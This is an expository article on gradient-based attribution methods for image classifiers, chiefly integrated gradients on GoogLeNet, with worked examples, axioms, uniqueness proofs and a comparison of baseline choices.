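# Integrated gradients and dot-product attribution for image classifiers

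## Image classifiers, gradients and attribution scores

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, these methods give each pixel, or each unit inside the network, a number called an attribution score for how much it contributed to a chosen output. A heatmap of the scores over the positions of the image is a saliency map. Researchers use these maps to check, for instance, whether a network classified a photograph as "greyhound" because of the dog or because of something else in the frame. The methods need little computation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that they take one or a few passes through the network, while methods that alter the inputs one at a time need at least as many passes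 as there are inputs. The scores are harder to interpret than to compute, and their meaning depends on what a gradient measures.

### From pixels to class scores

Much of the research on attribution uses GoogLeNet, a network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers.

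The first layer of GoogLeNet is a convolution. A window of 7 by 7 pixels slides across the image in steps of two pixels, and at each position the layer multiplies the values in the window by a set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, and each filter comes to respond to some pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layer has 64 filters, so its output is a block of numbers 112 positions high, 112 wide and 64 deep. Each number is called an activation, and each of the 64 slices is called a channel. A channel holds one filter's activations at every position.

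A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows a convolution and replaces negative values with zero, leaving positive values unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without this or some other nonlinearity, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Pooling layers then shrink the grid by taking the largest activation in each small neighbourhood (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling).

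The grid in GoogLeNet shrinks to 7 by 7 positions over 22 layers with weights, while the number of channels grows to 1,024. Detectors deeper in the network respond to more specific things than edges. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes several GoogLeNet detectors for floppy ears, which seem to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. Average pooling then reduces each of the 1,024 channels to one number, and the last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these numbers, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all 1,000 exponentials.

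### The gradient of a logit

The whole network is a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, as the course notes for Stanford's *CS231n: Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* point out. The gradient of a logit is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input number. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 while keeping all other inputs fixed raises the logit by about 0.005.

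Software computes all 150,528 entries of the gradient in one backward pass, multiplying derivatives layer by layer from the logit back to the pixels. At a max pooling layer, the derivative goes to the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and the others get zero. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged where the incoming value was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose incoming values are 1, 0, −1 and −10. The derivatives arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1, and the ReLU step turns them into 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. Even the largest, 1.1, becomes zero, because its unit's incoming value was 0. A backward pass can also stop at a hidden layer, which gives the gradient with respect to that layer's activations. Dot-product attribution starts from this gradient.

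Most work in this field differentiates the logit rather than the probability. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise a class score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used the logit, since the probability of a class can rise just because other classes' scores fall. The gradient of the probability also nearly vanishes when the probability is close to 1. The derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

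### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the general attribution problem as finding, for an input of N numbers and one chosen output, N scores that give each input number's contribution to that output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this problem has infinitely many solutions, because there are N unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them. Researchers narrow the choice by requiring the scores to have certain properties, such as adding up to the output.

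In a linear model, an obvious attribution score for each pixel is its weight multiplied by its value. For example, the model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ takes an image of two pixels, and its gradient, (2, −1), is just its weights. For the input (3, 4), the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 4 = −4, which add up to the model's output, 2.

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a pixel changed a little, while the products measure contribution, or how much each pixel adds to or subtracts from the current output. If the input changes to (1, 4), the gradient is still (2, −1), but the contributions are 2 and −4, so the pixel with the smaller weight now matters more.

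Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how gradients differ from attribution scores. A model predicts capital after ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and an investor puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradient shows where an extra dollar would add more, and it is almost ten times larger for the second investment. Attribution scores show how much each investment contributes to the predicted total of 115,000 dollars, which is 105,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second.

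People confuse the two questions partly because the terminology is inconsistent. The same heatmap may be called a sensitivity map, a saliency map or a pixel attribution map. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on language models, proposes keeping "sensitivity" for the gradient and "saliency" for scores that also take the input's value into account, because a model can be sensitive to an input that mattered little for a given prediction. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) still uses this distinction, first computing a sensitivity map and then multiplying it by the input to get a contribution map.

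Even in the linear case, a contribution depends on a comparison with 0: the first pixel contributes 6 because the output would fall by 6 if that pixel were 0. If we add a constant to the model, so that f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 5, the output at (3, 4) becomes 7, but the contributions still sum to 2. This sum is the difference from the output at (0, 0), and the 5 is not assigned to any pixel. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) bases an impossibility argument on this constant, which gives a linear model with D inputs D + 1 parameters, one more than a saliency map has entries.

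### The first gradient maps

The plain gradient came first. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. A positive entry means that raising that feature a little would raise the probability, and its size gives the strength of the effect. In their main test, they trained a classifier to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations, and computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures with a known toxic effect had mostly positive gradients. For one of them, the epoxides, the gradients were slightly negative when the compound was a steroid. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to that effect, an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden.

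Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to large image networks. They too began with a linear model, in which the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. They then argued that a deep network is approximately linear near a given image, with the gradient as its weights. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and the map shows the largest in absolute value. They tested whether the maps pick out objects by using them to seed a colour-based segmentation and drawing a box around the result. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network had been trained without object locations. The gradient therefore carries information about where the object is, but this result does not show how much any pixel contributed. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class.

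Gradient times input multiplies each input value by its derivative, as we did to get 6 and −4 for the linear model. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, and reports much better maps than those of the plain gradient. Some of this improvement may be illusory, because multiplying by the image can copy the image's own edges onto the map, as *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out. The same paper notes that a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. If 0 stands for black, every pixel of a black ball on a white background scores 0, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. GoogLeNet subtracts the mean colour from its inputs, so the pixels that always score 0 are those of the mean colour.

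The same work tackled a more obvious defect. Plain gradient maps look like static, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to matter. They took an image, added noise too faint for a person to notice, and followed the derivatives for one pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

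SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise₁, …, x + noiseₙ

They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. (Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging gradients over a small window, to dampen the effect of outliers in the training data.)

Smilkov and colleagues, who invented SmoothGrad, judged by eye that its maps looked more coherent than the plain ones on 200 randomly chosen images. A more coherent map isn't necessarily more accurate, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels might faithfully show what the network uses. Averaging also leaves some noise. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), many of the noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at points that correspond to no possible image. The paper reports that this source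 accounts for up to 12.62% of the noise.

### Where the linear reading fails

None of these refinements solves the main problem, which occurs even with two pixels and one ReLU. Let g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). At (3, 4), the input to the ReLU is 1, so the output is 1. The gradient is (2, −1) as before, and gradient times input again gives 6 and −4, which sum to 2. But the output at (0, 0) is 0, so the two outputs differ by only 1.

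Setting pixels to zero one at a time shows where the scores go wrong:

| Pixels set to zero | Output | Drop from the original output of 1 | Drop predicted by gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | −4 | −4 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The score for the second pixel is exactly right, but the score for the first is six times too large. The gradient describes the function near (3, 4), and removing the first pixel moves the input to a region where the ReLU is off and a different formula holds. The actual drops from removing each pixel alone, 1 and −4, sum to −3, but removing both pixels lowers the output by 1. The effect of one pixel depends on whether the other is present, which a single number per pixel cannot represent.

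Gradient times input can also miss inputs that affect the output. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. The formula 0.1 + 0.2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) fits their numbers. At (−1, −1) the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is zero, so gradient times input assigns zero to both inputs, although changing them from 0 to −1 lowered the output by 0.4. Baehrens and colleagues had earlier described a smooth version of the problem. At the centre of a cluster of data points, where the class probability peaks, the gradient is zero even along the one coordinate that separates the classes.

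Ancona and colleagues proved this formally. They compared gradient times input with three other methods that multiply the input by some form of gradient, and with the removal of single pixels. The scores from these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same scores. In their experiments, a shallow network for classifying film reviews came close to behaving linearly. Inception v3, a larger relative of GoogLeNet, did not, and the gradient-based methods were a poor guide even to whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

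Gradient times input is nevertheless at the core of many later methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a sufficiently smooth model, any method satisfying three popular requirements equals gradient times input plus a remainder. One of the three is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. Gradient times input fails this requirement in the table above, but integrated gradients meets it by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the image.

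## Integrated gradients on an object-recognition network

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, researchers at Google, developed integrated gradients using GoogLeNet as their main example. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) showed that the network's output flattens around ordinary photographs and proposed averaging gradients as a remedy. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gave the method its standard form and defended it with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have.

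### Saturation

A network saturates when its output stops responding to an input that matters. The 2017 paper gives the example of a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

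Integrated gradients averages the derivative over all points between 0 and 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change in the input gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

To test whether GoogLeNet saturates, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet photographs and multiplied the pixel values in each by a factor α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at around α = 0.2, a fifth of the original brightness. The logits and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the effect isn't just a result of probabilities being unable to exceed 1. GoogLeNet is accurate despite this saturation. The researchers guess that the gradients of important features are large early in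 training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well.

GoogLeNet classified one photograph as "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was using the background, the researchers blacked out those regions. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera. In dimmed versions of the original photograph, at low values of α, the largest gradients fell on the camera.

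### The formula and the sum

For an output F, an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated-gradients score of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the derivative along this line, and the factor in front is how much the input differs from its baseline value.

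The two-pixel network g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1), on which gradient times input failed, is a good test. The line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 4) consists of the points (3α, 4α), where the value entering the ReLU is 6α − 4α − 1 = 2α − 1. The ReLU is off for the first half of the line and on for the second half, so the average gradient is half of (2, −1), or (1, −1/2). The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 4 × (−1/2) = −2. They sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, whereas the gradient times input scores, 6 and −4, sum to 2. The integrated gradients scores still don't match the drops from setting each pixel to zero alone, which were 1 and −4.

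The method also handles the network of Shrikumar and colleagues, 0.1 + 0.2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2), whose gradient is zero at (−1, −1). The ReLU is active for the first two thirds of the straight line from (0, 0) to that point. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are about −0.13 and −0.27, which together account for the whole drop of 0.4 in the output.

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a network like GoogLeNet, so software replaces it with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

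IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

With a black baseline and m = 50, the program makes 50 copies of the photograph at 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of its brightness. It runs one backward pass per copy to get 50 gradients, averages them entry by entry, and multiplies each average by the corresponding pixel value.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network took 100 to 1,000. To check the approximation, they recommend adding up all the scores, comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′), and using more steps if the two disagree. For g the total should be 1. Five steps give 1.2, because three of the five points fall in the half where the ReLU is on. With 21 steps the total is 1.05, and with 101 steps it is 1.01. This check finds only errors in the arithmetic, so the total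 can be right even when the baseline is a poor choice.

### Why the scores add up

The property behind this check is completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at the fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, so that φ(0) = F(x′) and φ(1) = F(x). As α grows, each input changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the output changes:

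φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem, the integral of φ′ from 0 to 1 is φ(1) − φ(0), or F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof needs care for networks with ReLUs and max pooling, which have no derivative at the points where they switch. The 2017 paper requires only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this condition is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase function is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. In their own proof, Lerma and Lucas assume that F is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple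 of the change in the input. Common deep networks meet this condition. F must also have a gradient at almost every point of the line itself. For max(x₁, x₂), the two inputs are equal all along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and the scores are undefined.

### The axioms, and two methods that break one

Completeness alone leaves a great deal open, since one could satisfy it by giving the entire difference to the top-left pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues list five further axioms:

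| Axiom | Requirement | Why integrated gradients meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one place only, and their outputs differ, the score there is not zero | Unchanged inputs score 0, so the changed one gets the whole difference |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | The formula uses only the gradient of the function |
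| Dummy | An input that never affects the output scores 0 | Its derivative is zero all along the line |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G | Derivatives and integrals are linear |
| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values and equal baseline values, they get equal scores | The two inputs stay equal all along the straight line, and so do their derivatives |

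The single-input network above shows that plain gradients violate sensitivity. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also violate it. They discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, so they can give a score of 0 to an input that lowers the output.

Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), satisfy sensitivity but violate implementation invariance. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the network on both the image and a baseline. It replaces each unit's derivative in backpropagation with a slope, the change in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. This slope can be nonzero even where the derivative is zero. LRP divides the output score among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, keeping the total constant.

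The counterexample in the 2017 paper uses two small networks:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The values entering the outer ReLUs of A and B differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks then output 0, so A and B are the same function. Take the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), between which the output rises from 0 to 1. In A, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 1/2. The first input adds 3 to that value and the second subtracts 1. DeepLIFT multiplies these changes by the slope, which gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1. The two inputs change that value by 2 and −1, so their scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, because the outer ReLU switches on halfway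 along the line in each. LRP also gives different scores for A and B.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not in general for slopes over large steps. (The inequality they print to illustrate this is in fact an equality for single numbers, since the middle terms cancel. The rule fails for such slopes where several inputs feed into one nonlinear unit, as they do here.) They object to scores that depend on the implementation because training can arrive at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and an explanation should not depend on which set it reached. This is convincing if the question is how a network's output depends on its pixels, but someone who studies the hidden layers may want the scores to depend on the network's internal computation.

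The methods are also closer to one another than the counterexample suggests. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when the change from baseline to input is split into ever smaller steps. They also note that one variant of LRP equals gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms, so on those networks it can't depend on the implementation. This result doesn't apply to A and B, which both contain a constant term, the −1.

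### Sharing out a cost

The integrated gradients formula is older than deep learning. Economists who study cost sharing ask how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants, given a function that computes the total cost from their demands. The Aumann-Shapley method, from 1974, scales all demands up together from zero to their actual levels. For each unit demanded, a participant pays the average marginal cost along the way. Suppose the cost is (x₁ + x₂)² and the demands are 1 and 3, for a total of 16. An extra unit from either participant costs 2(x₁ + x₂), which averages 4 as the demands grow, so the participants pay 4 and 12. Integrated gradients is the same calculation with pixel values in place of demands, a class score in place of the cost, and a black image in place of zero demand.

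Shapley-Shubik, an alternative method from cost sharing, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. Each input's score is the change in output when it is switched, averaged over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). If x₁ is switched first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets the whole increase of 1. In the opposite order, x₁ gets it, so the average scores are (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients follows the points (α, 3α) from the baseline to the input. Since x₁ is the smaller number along this path, the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the scores are (1, 0).

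The authors call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. One argument for (1, 0) is that x₁ is the bottleneck, since x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing the output. However, setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero, which is hard to guess from its score of 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours integrated gradients more clearly. When the output is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and both inputs are 2, Shapley-Shubik divides the output equally between them, whereas integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to x₁ because x₁ is 100 of the 101 factors in the product.

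Trying every order in which to switch the pixels would take too much computation in practice. A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and 10,000! possible orders, and even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Switching pixels one by one also produces mixtures of photograph and black image unlike anything in the training data, and the authors suspect that these could distort the scores.

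### Photographs and retinal images

For GoogLeNet, Sundararajan and colleagues chose the probability of the top class as the output and a black image as the baseline. This probability is close to zero for the black image, so the scores sum to nearly the whole probability for the photograph. They combined the three colour scores of each pixel and scaled the brightness of the photograph by the result. They printed each resulting map beside one made with gradient times input, and concluded that integrated gradients better reflects the distinctive features of the photograph. They judged this from examples, and the paper contains no measurement to support it.

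The 2016 preprint does contain measurements, but they compare integrated gradients with a weaker method, the plain gradient. In a deletion test on 150 photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, a tenth of the image, in batches of 100. The class probability fell further when they scored the pixels with integrated gradients. They also tested 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. In 82 of these, integrated gradients placed a larger share of the total score inside the box than the plain gradient did. The average difference was 8.4%.

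The authors explain why neither test settles the question. Probabilities may fall because the network was not trained on photographs with black patches in them. And a network may rightly use pixels outside the box, as in a picture of a cabbage butterfly where the map also highlights the leaf. The tests also can't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of multiplying by the image, because integrated gradients multiplies by the pixel values and the plain gradient does not. The researchers ultimately relied on what they called "eyeballing", which they admitted is subjective and prone to cherry-picking. By 2017 they had concluded that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network or an unnatural test image, so they turned to axioms.

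The retinal example uses a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues again used a black baseline, and drew positive scores in green and negative scores in red over a grey version of the photograph. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge. The researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. The paper shows a single retina, on which they had marked the visible lesions for comparison, so the example illustrates how a doctor might use the method but doesn't establish how often the map would be right.

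The maps also helped somewhat to diagnose mistakes. For two photographs that GoogLeNet had misclassified, Sundararajan and colleagues computed one map for the network's label and another for the correct label. One photograph contained two objects, and each map highlighted the matching one, so the network had apparently recognised both but ranked them in the wrong order. In the other photograph, the network had labelled a cricket as a mantis. The two maps were very similar, and the one for "mantis" highlighted the cricket, which suggested that the network had failed to recognise it.

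The strongest example comes from a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several carbon atoms received exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers examined the architecture and found that the network could not distinguish such atoms because it had only one convolution layer. The scores led them to this limitation, which anyone could confirm without using the scores.

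### How much comes from the flat part

The usual argument for integrated gradients is that the line from the baseline to the image passes through a region where the output is still rising, so the average includes informative gradients. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each line at the point where the logit had made 90% of its rise and computed scores for the two parts separately. For Inception-v3, this point was on average 28% of the way from the baseline to the photograph.

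By completeness, the scores from the remaining 72% of the line, the flat piece, sum to only a tenth of the total. This sum is small because large positive and negative scores cancelled each other. Their overall magnitude was about 2.5 times that of the scores from the rising piece (about 1.8 times on ResNet-50 and VGG-19), because the flat piece is long, even though each gradient on it is weaker. For Inception-v3, the finished map therefore resembled the map from the flat piece (a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same pattern) more than the map from the rising piece (0.63).

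The flat piece also appears to make the maps worse. Miglani and colleagues tested this by deleting pixels in order of their scores. The ranking from the rising piece alone separated important from unimportant pixels better than the full ranking did, and the ranking from the flat piece did worst. This test also blacks out pixels, so the earlier doubts about unnatural images apply. Still, averaging seems to guarantee the right total without removing the noise that saturation causes.

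This experiment used logits as the output, while the GoogLeNet maps of 2017 used probabilities. The difference matters because the gradient of the probability nearly vanishes for confident predictions, which reduces the flat piece's contribution, although the noise remains for less confident ones.

### Whether the method is unique

If several methods satisfy the same axioms, the axioms can't justify choosing one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that they do single out integrated gradients, and the argument runs through a larger family called path methods. A path method replaces the straight line with some other path γ from the baseline to the input:

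scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

For F = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the straight-line path gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 1/2 each. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because the output doesn't change until x₂ does. The scores sum to 1 on both paths.

Citing a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004, the 2017 paper states that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It also states that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. The proof supposes a path on which one of two inputs is further along than the other for part of the way. It then constructs a function that treats the two inputs alike and changes only during that part, and shows that the inputs get unequal scores. The paper makes an exception for averages over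 several paths, such as Shapley-Shubik, which can also satisfy all the axioms.

Both claims are false as stated. Friedman's theorem applies to costs that never fall when demand rises and to cost shares that are never negative, but a network's output can fall when an input rises, and attribution scores can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that, because of these differences, the axioms also allow paths that double back on themselves. For x₁x₂, one such path makes a full counterclockwise lap of the unit square, then goes along the bottom edge and up the right side to (1, 1). It gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores sum to 1 and the method satisfies all four axioms, yet x₁ gets a negative score even though increasing it never lowers the product on the square. An average over paths that go steadily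 from baseline to input could not produce this negative score.

The claim about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baseline values. A path that is straight in those cases may bend in all others, as Lerma and Lucas showed. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Inputs that change by the same amount move together along the path, so it preserves symmetry. But for x₁x₂ at (1, 1/2), with the baseline (0, 0), the path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while integrated gradients gives 0.25 and 0.25. Lerma and Lucas consider their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight-line paths, but it means that the original axioms don't require them.

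Later work repaired the argument by adding axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues introduced non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when moving inputs from their baseline values toward their actual values never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom allows only path methods whose paths are such that no input reverses direction, and averages of those methods. The proof adds a linear function to the network's output, steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's contribution.

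To get from there to the straight line, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use affine scale invariance, the requirement that scores not depend on units, so that a model with a temperature input gives the same scores in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. This forces a path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline, and excludes the bending path above. They prove four characterizations in all:

| Methods considered | Properties that only integrated gradients satisfies together |
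| --- | --- |
| Path methods with a single path that never doubles back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for networks with ReLUs) |
| All attribution methods, for smooth (analytic) functions only | Dividing a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, continuity under Taylor approximation |

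Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, each score is proportional to its input, as with the payments of 4 and 12. Symmetric monotonicity means that if the derivative for one input is never larger than the derivative for another, its score per unit of change can't be larger either.

These theorems are sound, but they are only as persuasive as their axioms, and some of the new axioms are harder to defend for images than completeness or dummy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining networks. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and expect that properties suited to other purposes would rule out integrated gradients. Researchers have continued to propose variants with other paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defends a curved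 path by arguing that it preserves symmetry for the particular network under study, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reviews each axiom and gives up one. The characterizations also leave the choice of baseline to the user.

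## How the baseline and the path change the result

The baseline can affect which pixels a map shows, because each pixel's integrated-gradients score is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. A pixel that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, however large the gradient.

For the two-pixel network g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) at (3, 4), the baseline (0, 0) gave scores of 3 and −2. If the baseline is (3, 0) instead, the line consists of the points (3, 4α), and the value entering the ReLU falls from 5 to 1. Because this value stays positive, the gradient is (2, −1) all along the line, and the scores are 0 × 2 = 0 and 4 × (−1) = −4. They correctly sum to the difference between the outputs, 1 − 5. But the first pixel now scores 0, even though setting it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

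### Choosing a baseline for photographs

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show the same effect in Inception V4, a successor of GoogLeNet. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale did not highlight the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with parts of that colour. In their medical example, a network predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar level of 0 would get a score of 0, even though it would be fatal.

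Integrated gradients gives black pixels no attribution when the baseline is black. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method, accepts this because a baseline is meant to represent the absence of any feature, and an absent feature should get no credit. This reasoning works if black means that nothing is there, but in a photograph black can be the colour of the object.

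Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives. Each one changes what the scores explain, and most have a blind spot of their own:

| Baseline | Question the scores answer | Pixels that get little or no credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black image | Why this output rather than the output for a black image? | Black ones |
| White image | Why this output rather than the output for a white image? | White ones |
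| Blurred copy of the image | What did the fine detail add? | Those in smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes |
| Farthest valid image, with every value moved to the more distant end of its range | Why this output rather than the output for something like a negative? | None, but the baseline still contains the outlines of the object |
| Random noise | Why this output rather than the output for an image without structure? | Those that happen to match the noise |
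| Many training images, averaging the scores | Why this output rather than the average output for such images? | Those close to typical values |

A noise baseline can be drawn uniformly from the range of pixel values or from a Gaussian centred on the image. In both cases, a single baseline leaves random gaps in the attribution map, and averaging the maps from many baselines fills them in.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines by taking 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. The replacement pixels therefore act as a baseline too, and the test may favour maps made with a similar one. In a second test, they blanked out a box around the centre of each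 map. All the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

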